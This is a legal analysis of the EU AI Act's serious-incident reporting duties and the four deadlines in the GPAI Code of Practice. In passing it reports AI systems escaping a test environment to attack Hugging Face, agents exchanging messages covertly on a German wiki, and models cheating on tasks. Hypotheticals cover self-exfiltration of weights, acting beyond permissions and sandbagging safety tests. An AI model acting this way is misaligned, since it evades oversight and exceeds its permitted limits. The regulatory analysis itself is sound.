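# Reporting deadlines and staged reports for serious incidents in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

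## The legal duty and the Code that gives it deadlines

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers of large AI models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company that signs this chapter agrees to send a first report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days of learning that its model was involved in an incident, depending on the kind of harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a complete report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. The Act itself requires companies to report but doesn't specify a number of days. It is still unclear whether the Code's timetable suits the work of finding out what part a model played, and the incidents of 2026 gave this question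 practical importance.

### Models, providers and the AI Office

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot with its interface, tools and filters. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that a general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Other companies can build such a model into many different products. The model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market.

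All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The EU AI Act adds further duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models). Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. In practice, the first test is whether training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a threshold that is under review according to the Commission's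 *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents.

Those reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. National authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems, though the AI Office also oversees systems whose provider made the underlying model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) notes.

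### What Article 55 requires

Paragraph 1, point (c), of the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires a provider of a systemic-risk model to keep track of serious incidents and document them. The provider must also report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The only timing requirement is that the provider report "without undue delay".

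That phrase leaves providers to judge how much delay is acceptable. The Commission has drafted guidance on incident reporting, but the law firm Freshfields points out that it covers only Article 73, the parallel duty for high-risk AI systems such as those used in medical or employment decisions. The draft does not explain what the phrase means for model providers.

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident. The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms:

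- a person's death, or serious damage to someone's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or to the environment

The definition covers harm caused "directly or indirectly", so the causal link can be loose, but the harm has to occur. It therefore excludes near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not.

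The definition also fits Article 55 poorly because it refers to an AI system, while Article 55 binds providers of models. On a strict reading, a provider could argue that a fault in a model counts only once it shows up as an incident in some system. *Recital 115* of the Act supports a broader reading, since it describes the trigger as a case where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But a recital guides interpretation without creating a duty of its own, so it does not fully resolve the mismatch. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law-firm briefing, paraphrases the definition as the malfunctioning of a general-purpose model, which is probably what the lawmakers meant but not what they enacted. The mismatch may matter less for AI agents, because a model with tools and a task is arguably already a system, even inside a laboratory.

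It is also unclear whether the duty applies before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release, yet the recital mentions development, and the Code's reporting commitment covers a model's entire life. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has generally placed the model on the market. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover systemic-risk models.

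In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Euractiv's article on a different OpenAI incident, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to be reportable.

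### Where the numbers come from, and who has accepted them

Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that carries a legal presumption of conformity). Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the reporting rules in Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, with the deadlines in Measure 9.3. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

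Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed Elon Musk's xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The reporting deadlines matter to fewer companies than the list suggests, because that chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models, and many of the 21 are small firms or firms with specialised products. A company without such a model may also sign the chapter, but the public list does not show which of the 21 have done so.

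Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign the Code. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, and neither was the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

A company that has not signed the Code is still bound by Article 55, but not by the Code's fixed deadlines. It has to show compliance by "alternative adequate means". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this involves reporting its measures to the AI Office and explaining why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works. The Code therefore still affects non-signatories. A provider that allowed itself 30 days to report a cyberattack would not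 breach a fixed deadline, but it would need a good explanation of why 30 days was not undue delay when its competitors had agreed to five.

The European Commission confirms that a company may withdraw its signature at any time. It would then be in the same position as Meta, which did not sign. Smaller companies may be exempted from some reporting commitments.

### What a missed deadline means in law

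The Commission can fine companies for infringing the Act, but the Code is not legislation, and missing one of its deadlines does not in itself break the law. If a signatory had five days to send its first report and took eight, the Commission could penalise it for the late report only if it found that the company had reported with undue delay under Article 55.

In most cases the missed deadline would be strong evidence for that finding. The company had accepted five days as workable, and the Commission had endorsed the Code that contains the figure. The Commission also says it will focus its enforcement on signatories' adherence to the Code, so its staff would look for late reports. In its defence, the company could invoke the words "save in exceptional circumstances" in Measure 9.3, or show that it reported as soon as it had any reliable information. Soon after signing, it could also point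 to the AI Office's promise to treat incomplete implementation as good faith and to help put it right.

Meeting the deadline is not a complete defence either. The Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Each reporting window is a maximum ("not later than"), and the commitment above it repeats the Act's phrase "without undue delay". If a company knows everything a first report requires on day three but waits until day fifteen, it has met the Code's deadline, but the AI Office could still argue that it breached Article 55. This is an inference from the two texts, and enforcement is too recent for case law to have tested it.

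The Code adds a category of incident that Article 3(49) lacks, serious cybersecurity breaches, which include the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model). But its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. A company could therefore claim that a breach leading to none of the Act's four harms was not a serious incident, and that the five-day deadline never applied. The AI Office could answer that the signatories agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and that stolen weights clearly pose such a risk. Both arguments have support in the text. Reporting as a precaution does little to increase a company's liability, since the Code's recitals state that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Act's confidentiality rules also cover what the company sends.

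### Dates and powers

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act site, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first twelve months, providers of new models had a legal duty to report that the Commission could not enforce. The attack on Hugging Face took place in the last weeks of that period.

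The AI Office has been able to request information under Article 91 since August 2026, and first used this power later that month. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the company must supply, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq describes. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that investigators may also interview employees and that the office had gained 38 staff. The Commission can also order corrective measures, up to recalling a model from the market.

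Fines can reach EUR 15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above EUR 500 million, 3% of that turnover. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its operator can prove compliance would hurt more than a single penalty. This seems plausible for incident reports, because a few days' lateness is weak grounds for a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, while an unreported incident gives the AI Office a reason to look closely at the model itself.

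All of this depends on the office learning that something happened. The provider usually knows first, and outsiders may never find out. Two channels make the office somewhat less dependent on the provider. Staff and contractors of a provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). The complaints tool open to the general public does not accept complaints about general-purpose model duties. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check them. Uuk (2026) summarised the letter in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

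### The sequence of reports

Neither Article 55 nor the Code's reporting deadlines appear to have changed by early December 2026. The latest part of the Act to take effect, on 2 December, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026). Official work on the Code has so far been limited to interpreting the existing text. In July the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed how to monitor models after release, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least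 every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. If the text changes, the Office would invite signatories to sign again.

For a company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter, the sequence is as follows.

| Stage | Time limit | What the signatory does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | Starts the reporting window | Learns of its model's involvement in the incident |
| Initial report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after awareness, depending on the harm | Sends the basic facts: dates, harm, chain of events, the model and its involvement, the response so far or planned, and any recommendations to the authorities |
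| Intermediate reports | At least every four weeks after the initial report, while the incident remains unresolved | Updates the facts and adds further findings as they become available |
| Final report | 60 days after the incident's resolution | Sends all the required information, including a root cause analysis |

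## The four reporting windows

Under Measure 9.3, as Samwald and colleagues worded it, a signatory has to report within the set windows, even without proof, once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

Neither the Code nor the Act defines "serious" or "irreversible". The best official guide to these words is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The draft covers only high-risk systems, so its explanations apply to systemic-risk models only by analogy. However, the reporting duties for both use the same definition of a serious incident, and the law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that companies subject to both duties use the draft as a reference point.

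### Two days: critical infrastructure

The shortest window is two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. The model's provider would have to meet this deadline if, for example, an electricity company let an AI agent adjust the settings at a substation, and the agent overloaded a transformer until it burned out and a replacement took two years to arrive.

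Article 3(62) of the Act uses the definition of critical infrastructure in an EU directive on the resilience of critical entities. The term covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary to provide an essential service. Both a power plant and a hospital's records system could count.

The Commission's bar for "serious" is fairly low. A disruption qualifies if it might result in an imminent threat to life, if it destroys key infrastructure, or even if it disrupts social and economic activities. "Irreversible" is much harder to meet. The Commission's examples are:

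- damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or that destroys specialised equipment with no ready replacement
- contamination of water, soil or air
- permanent loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries
- permanent loss of a critical node, such as a substation or rail junction, that would take years to repair or replace
- loss of a satellite that would typically take years to replace

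A twelve-hour blackout across a city is serious, but it is probably not irreversible if the operator restores power without lasting damage. The two-day window would then not apply, even if the city's emergency services badly needed the information.

Finding out whether damage is permanent can also take more than two days. For high-risk systems, the European Commission wants an initial report within two days even if this is still unclear. The Code has no equivalent rule. Its "reasonable likelihood" test concerns the link between the model and the disruption, so it does not cover a company that is sure of the link but unsure whether engineers can undo the damage. A cautious signatory would report within two days anyway.

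### Five days: cybersecurity breaches and stolen weights

The five-day window is for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Exfiltration means taking data out of protected storage. The wording covers both theft of the weights by an unauthorised person and self-exfiltration, in which the model takes them itself. For example, a model in an internal test might find a password for the server that holds its weights and copy them to a rented computer outside the company. The copy could then run without the provider's safeguards.

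The glossary's definition of exfiltration is broader than the everyday meaning because it covers "access or transfer" and includes "associated assets" as well as weights. Under the Code, an intruder who opens the weights but fails to download them has still exfiltrated them. The Code does not explain what the associated assets are, but they might include the software needed to run the model.

The Code also does not define a serious cybersecurity breach. Its glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers, so theft of weights always counts as serious. By the same logic, every cyberattack would be a serious breach, and a provider would have to report even a single phishing email that one user wrote with its model's help. The drafters can hardly have wanted that. The more sensible reading is that a cyberattack must also be serious to count, but the Code gives no threshold.

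The drafters clearly meant this window to cover thefts of model weights by human hackers, since the glossary definition mentions "an unauthorised actor" alongside the model itself. But Measure 9.3 applies when the involvement of the model "led to" the breach, and a model does nothing to bring about an ordinary theft of its weights. Read literally, the measure would exclude such thefts.

### Ten and fifteen days: death and other harm

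The reporting deadline depends on the outcome, even when the fault in the model is the same. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine, and they do. The provider has 10 days to report if the person dies, and 15 days if they survive after a week in hospital.

The 15-day window covers serious harm to health, which the Code specifies may be mental or physical, as well as serious harm to property or the environment and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft contains a test for each:

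- **Health:** examples include a life-threatening illness or injury, a stay in hospital, and a psychological illness that keeps someone from functioning day to day.
- **Property:** the damage must leave the property unfit for its purpose. The repair cost is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is EUR 10,000 for a machine that cost EUR 200,000.
- **Environment:** the factors are the original condition of the environment and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.
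- **Fundamental rights:** the infringement must significantly interfere with rights in the EU Charter on a large scale. One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

The fundamental-rights test in the Commission's draft is narrower than the one in the Act. Article 3(49) uses the word "serious" for the other harms but not for fundamental-rights infringements. The Commission adds that requirement, arguing that the reporting duty concerns only serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. A model provider that followed the draft would not report discrimination against a single person. The AI Office has not said whether it accepts the same limit for systemic-risk models.

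The Commission's draft treats harm as indirectly caused by an AI system if it probably would not have happened without the system's error. Its example is a faulty scan analysis that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The draft excludes harm from uses that the provider could not reasonably foresee. This exclusion is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use.

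### Why a death gets more time than a network breach

The reporting windows run from 2 to 15 days, and severity cannot fully explain the differences between them. A company has twice as long to report a death as a network breach, although a death is graver than most breaches. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, describes the length of the window as "depending on the severity of the incident".

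The order of the windows may reflect how urgently people outside the company need to act. When a power network fails, hospitals may need generators. When an attacker exploits a flaw in widely used software, other organisations need to fix it before they are attacked. After a death, the authorities mainly need to understand what happened, and a more accurate account may justify waiting a few more days.

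The Code's wording gives this reading some support. Under Commitment 9, both the resources a signatory devotes to incident reporting and the level of detail in its reports depend on the severity of the incident, but the drafters did not mention severity when they set the deadlines.

But urgency does not fully explain the deadlines either. The chatbot that recommended a lethal dose to one person could give the next person the same answer, so it needs correcting just as quickly whether the first person died or survived. The difference between 10 and 15 days is easier to explain by how serious the harm is. A chemical spill that is still spreading needs an outside response immediately, yet it falls in the 15-day window unless it also disrupts critical infrastructure. The two-day window requires irreversible damage, although outside help is often most useful while damage is still reversible.

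The Code probably took some of its windows from existing EU law. Three of its four windows match the deadlines in Article 73 for high-risk AI systems, and EU medical-device rules use the same three numbers.

| Event | Listed in Article 3(49)? | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Measure 9.3 (systemic-risk models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | 2 days |
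| Serious cybersecurity breach | No | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Yes | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | Only if it causes a listed harm | 2 days | No separate window |

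If the drafters copied the other three figures, the five-day window is the only one they chose themselves, and also the one the urgency reading explains best.

The Code of Practice does not copy the AI Act's rule on widespread infringements, which are unlawful acts that harm people's collective interests in several member states. Under that rule, the provider of a high-risk system has two days to report a serious incident of this kind. If a general-purpose model discriminated against people in ten countries, its provider would have 15 days. This omission is strange because other companies build such models into products across the whole EU market.

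No official source appears to confirm any of these explanations. The European Commission's draft lists the aims of reporting under Article 73 as early warning, accountability, timely corrective action and public trust. Those are reasons for short deadlines, but they do not explain why some harms have shorter deadlines than others. The Code's recital on serious incidents is about keeping records before anything goes wrong.

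Some experts doubt that a breach needs such a fast report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that only a small subset of the most severe incidents requires a rapid response from law enforcement and others. They mainly discuss American state laws, but they say the attack on Hugging Face may allow a slower report, so that the company can concentrate on containing the damage. Where a quick report would interfere with that work, they propose a simple notice first and a thorough report later.

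The argument is convincing for an attack that is over and whose victim already knows about it. It is weaker for stolen weights, because the provider may be the only party that knows of the theft. Five days may even be too long for an attack still in progress, since most of the damage could be done by then.

### Whether a breach has to cause one of the Act's harms

The five-day window can be read in two ways because a cybersecurity breach is not among the Act's four harms. It could require signatories to report every serious breach, or only breaches that lead to one of those harms.

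Suppose a company discovers that hackers have copied its model's weights but finds no sign that they have used them. The company has five days to report the theft on the wider reading, but nothing to report yet on the narrower one. The theft would be hard to classify as serious harm to property, because the company can still use its own copy as before.

The best argument for the wider reading is that the drafters explicitly named the theft of weights. Any deaths or destruction from such a theft would usually come later, from what the thieves do with the weights. If the company could wait for that harm before reporting, the AI Office would usually hear about the theft too late to help prevent the harm, which would defeat the Code's purpose of reducing systemic risk.

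The narrower reading rests on the priority the Code gives to the Act's definitions. The drafters are also unlikely to have created a new duty in a list of deadlines. The five-day window would still have a purpose under this reading. A provider would have five days to report a cyberattack that ruined a factory's machines, but 15 days to report the same damage from an ordinary malfunction.

The wider reading seems to fit the Code better, and the narrower one seems to fit the Act better. A signatory that did not report a theft with no further consequences would probably break its commitment under the Code, but not necessarily the reporting duty in Article 55. The AI Office could still ask whether the company had met its separate duty to protect the model.

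The two readings sometimes lead to the same result. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a breach that exposes the data of millions of people could itself be one of the Act's four harms. If Herbosch and Bastians are right that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act, the choice between the readings did not matter in that case.

Official practice has not settled the point. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law-firm briefing, lists the five-day window without a requirement of further harm. Financial Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' attacks on other companies before disclosing the attacks publicly. The officials it quoted described this as bilateral contact and did not mention a reporting window.

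### One event in two windows

The Code has no rule for a single event that causes several kinds of harm. Each window has its own condition and deadline, so the natural reading is that every window whose condition is met applies, and the shortest one determines when the initial report is due.

In a hypothetical case, criminals use a model to attack a hospital with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. The provider learns on day 0 that its model was involved. It must report the attack by day 5 because it is a cybersecurity breach. If a patient dies because doctors cannot open her records, the provider must report the death by day 10. If the hospital can never recover its patient records, the attack is also an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which the provider must report by day 2. One report on day 2 could cover everything known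 by then.

The harms may emerge later. If the hospital discovers on day 20 that its backups are unusable, then on a literal reading the two-day deadline passed 18 days earlier, because the window starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement, not of the harm. A company that had reported the breach on day 5 could add the new facts in an intermediate report, and the AI Office would have little reason to object, but a company that had waited until day 10 would be in a worse position. The safest course is to treat any serious disruption of infrastructure as a two-day case from the start.

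If several similar incidents occur within the reporting timelines, the Code lets the signatory include them in its report on the first one, as long as it meets the deadline for the first. This saves work when one fault causes the same harm in many places, but it could also extend the deadline for reporting a more serious harm that follows a less serious one. Say a provider learns on day 0 that its chatbot's medical advice has injured someone, and on day 2 that the same advice has killed someone else. If the provider reports the death separately, it must do so by day 12. If it groups the two incidents, the wording appears to give it until day 15. This is probably unintended, and the AI Office could argue that an injury and a death are not similar incidents.

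### Events with no window

Measure 9.3 covers all four harms in Article 3(49), so the Act does not require the provider to report an event that fits none of the windows.

The clearest example is an AI agent that acts outside its permission without causing measurable damage. An agent asked to summarise documents might open an account with an outside cloud service and continue its work there. Nobody is hurt, nothing is missing, and signing up in the ordinary way is hardly a cyberattack. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identified this gap after OpenAI's agents used an abandoned website to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed receiving a report, but neither it nor OpenAI had explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil.

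Several other events that the AI Office would want to know about have no window:

- a model causes a blackout that engineers fully reverse, without a cyberattack or any injuries
- a model tries to copy its own weights, and the company stops it before it reaches them
- a model gives useful advice on making a biological weapon to someone whom the police arrest before he can use it
- a model deliberately performs badly in a safety test to hide what it can do

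The AI Office may still learn of some of these events indirectly. When a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must reassess its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages those risks. If it revises the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of final approval. But the Code sets no number of days for the reassessment itself, so the AI Office could receive the new version months after the event.

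Arnold and Llerena think model theft and loss of control over a model should be reportable even when they cause no harm, because governments need the information before harm occurs. The five-day window already covers theft on its wider reading, but the Code has no window for loss of control.

A broader duty could produce many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, the AI Office would struggle to pick out the important reports. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change what governments understand about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safeguards. That test would probably have covered the German wiki, but it would leave each company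 to decide which of its models' actions were surprising enough to report.

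## When the clock starts and how the days are counted

Every reporting period in Measure 9.3 starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", not when the incident occurs or when they first hear of the harm. A company could read about a cyberattack, trace it to its own model three weeks later, and still have five days from then to report it.

The rule for high-risk systems is stricter. Under *Article 73* of the Act, a provider must report a death as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link with its system, and no later than 10 days after it becomes aware of the serious incident. The 10 days therefore appear to include the time the provider spends tracing the death to its system. Under the Code, a signatory does that work before its window opens, so the short windows are easier to meet than they look, although the duty to report "without undue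 delay" still limits how slowly a company can investigate.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how far apart the two dates can be. As Arnold and Llerena recount, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents ran on its models. A five-day deadline counted from Hugging Face's disclosure would have expired on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Under the Code, however, OpenAI's five days began when it became aware that its own models were involved.

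### From the first signal to awareness

The Code does not define awareness. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he can safely mix two cleaning products, and he inhales the resulting gas. If the harm is serious, the provider has 15 days to report it, but that period could start on any of at least four dates.

| Date | Event | Deadline if the clock starts here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The man inhales the gas | 16 March |
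| 3 March | His sister complains to the company that "a chatbot" gave him the advice | 18 March |
| 8 March | Staff find the conversation in the company's logs | 23 March |
| 12 March | A hospital letter shows lasting lung damage | 27 March |

Under this wording, the clock can't start on 1 March, because nobody at the company knew anything yet. It probably doesn't start on 3 March either, unless the sister named the product or attached a screenshot. Without those details, the company knew about an injury and a chatbot, but not that the chatbot was its own. The best fit is 8 March, when staff learned that their model was involved.

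The case for 12 March is that a company can't be aware of its model's part in a serious incident before it knows that the incident is serious. The Code's recital on incident reporting gives this some support by referring to when signatories "become aware of a serious incident". But under this reading, a company could delay the start of the clock by putting off its assessment of the harm.

It would make sense to distinguish harm that happens later from harm that the company assesses later. If the man seemed well on 8 March and fell gravely ill on 12 March, there was no serious incident to report on 8 March. If he was already in intensive care on 8 March, the company should not get four extra days just because nobody there asked about his condition. The Code does not draw this distinction, so a cautious signatory would count from 8 March in both cases.

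The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of its detection, and the "awareness date of reportability". In the example these would probably be 1, 3 and 12 March. The form therefore separates hearing about an event from realising that it is reportable, but it does not specify which one starts the reporting period. It has no field for the day the company linked the harm to its system, which is the date that matters most under the Code.

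### How much suspicion is enough

Awareness of a model's involvement has to include reasonable suspicion. The duty expressly covers links that a signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood", and the clock would never start in those cases if suspicion did not count as awareness.

"Involvement" more naturally means involvement that led to the harm than any use of the model, and the opening words of Measure 9.3 use the term that way. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot for a soup recipe in the morning and die of an overdose later that day. The provider can see her account in its logs but has no reason to suspect that the model caused her death. Three weeks later, the police find a second conversation in which the chatbot advised her on doses. If "involvement" meant any use, the 10-day deadline would have passed before the provider had anything to report.

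The Code gives no percentage for "reasonable likelihood", and act legal paraphrases it as "reasonable suspicion". That seems to require only some concrete ground for thinking that the model contributed. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems suggests a higher threshold, because its test of causation places "reasonably likely" beside "more probable" as if the two meant roughly the same.

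The lower threshold for suspicion seems to suit the Code better. The Code treats suspecting the link as an alternative to establishing it, and a company that thinks its model more likely than not caused the harm has nearly established the link. If a provider saw a 30% chance that its model had helped attackers break into a water company's network, the AI Office would want to know. The provider can also state in its report what it has not yet found out.

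With a low threshold for reporting, some reports will turn out to be wrong. The draft form for high-risk systems allows for this with a type of final report in which the provider explains why an incident proved "non-reportable". The Code has no such category, though a signatory could presumably give the same explanation in its final report.

The duty to report also covers incidents that a model causes indirectly, which is difficult to apply when several models interact. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft for assuming that one system causes each incident. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without explicit coordination.

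The draft's test of causation has the same problem. If ten agents from different companies jointly overload a payment network, the network might still have failed with any one of them absent, so each provider could conclude that its own model was not the cause. The AI Office could answer that all ten contributed "indirectly". Even then, the providers would have different deadlines, because each would discover its model's involvement on a different day. Measure 9.3 does not require the first provider that finds out to alert the others.

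### Whose knowledge counts

Measure 9.3 refers only to what "the Signatories" know and does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. At a large AI company, the first person to learn of an incident could be a support agent, a security engineer or a contractor who reviews flagged conversations.

It would be hard to argue that only senior management's awareness starts the clock. The drafters said so in the text when they wanted a deadline to depend on internal approval. For example, the deadline for sending the AI Office a revised Safety and Security Framework runs from the day the revision is "confirmed", which the glossary of Samwald and colleagues defines as having received the required approvals. Awareness has no similar definition, so a company cannot wait for an executive to sign off on the finding that its model was involved.

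Under the most workable reading, a company should count as aware of a serious incident once anyone responsible for managing the response to such incidents knows about it. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who has this responsibility, and it allows for executives who delegate parts of the work to operational managers, so knowledge at either level should count. Counting from the moment any employee sees a relevant message would be too strict, because a support agent may read hundreds of complaints a day without recognising the one that describes a serious incident.

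This reading could still benefit a company whose support desk takes two weeks to pass complaints to the incident team. The European Commission's October study of Commitment 8, the part of the Code that contains Measure 8.1, interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, and also considers *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read an EU rule so that it keeps its practical effect. The same approach to Measure 9.3 would count against a company that blamed a late report on its own slow procedures, particularly if the complaint came through a channel the company had set up for reporting incidents.

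In the German wiki case, the choice between these readings would have mattered little by the time OpenAI spoke publicly. TNW, citing Reuters, reported that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks.

### Whether a company gains time by not looking

On a literal reading of Measure 9.3, weaker monitoring can delay the deadline, because the clock starts when a signatory becomes aware of an incident, not when it should have become aware. A company that searches news reports once a week could learn of an incident six days later than one that searches daily, and its deadline would also be six days later. A company that keeps poor logs might never connect the harm to its model.

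The Code deals with this through a separate duty in Measure 9.1, which requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. A signatory that avoids looking for incidents would therefore break Measure 9.1 even if it met every deadline in Measure 9.3.

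But Measure 9.1 does not set how often a company must check, and it only requires signatories to "consider" the Code's methods for monitoring models after release. The AI Office would have to show that a company's monitoring was inadequate as a whole, which is harder than comparing two dates. The office has begun to gather the information it would need. According to Mondaq, the office's first information requests asked providers how they monitor models already on the market. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July meeting where the office discussed with signatories how information on models' real-world use could support such monitoring.

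This monitoring could still miss incidents inside a laboratory, because the Code defines it as starting when a model reaches the market. The general commitment to track serious incidents covers a model's whole life, but it gives no detailed method for internal tests.

A provider may also miss an incident unintentionally. OpenAI's agents made about 18,000 posts on the German wiki over two months, and TNW reports that outside researchers, not the company, discovered them.

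The model's provider may also be slow to learn of an incident when another company runs the product. The Commission's draft gives the user of a high-risk system 24 hours to tell the system's provider about a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. That list does not include the company that made the underlying model.

### Awareness in other EU rules

Other EU guidance defines awareness more precisely. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to send an early warning of serious security problems within 24 hours. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance of 27 July treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that attackers are exploiting a flaw or that a severe incident has compromised the product. The European Data Protection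 Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, uses the same phrase for personal data breaches.

"Reasonable certainty" is a higher standard than "reasonable likelihood". Suppose investigators find malicious software whose style resembles a model's output, but the provider no longer has the relevant logs. The provider might reasonably suspect its model but be far from certain. The clock would not have started under the cybersecurity test, but it probably would have under the Code. A signatory could still borrow the idea of a short initial assessment, since it needs some time to check whether a complaint is real and concerns its own model. However, the Code's deadlines are longer than 24 hours, so there is less reason to delay starting the clock.

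The Commission's draft on high-risk systems does not define "becomes aware". The closest it comes is a passage on operators of essential services that have reported a severe disruption under EU cybersecurity law. Under that passage, an irreversible disruption should count as a serious incident once the AI provider learns both that the operator has reported it and that the provider's system caused it. This suggests that awareness includes some knowledge of the cause, as it does under the Code.

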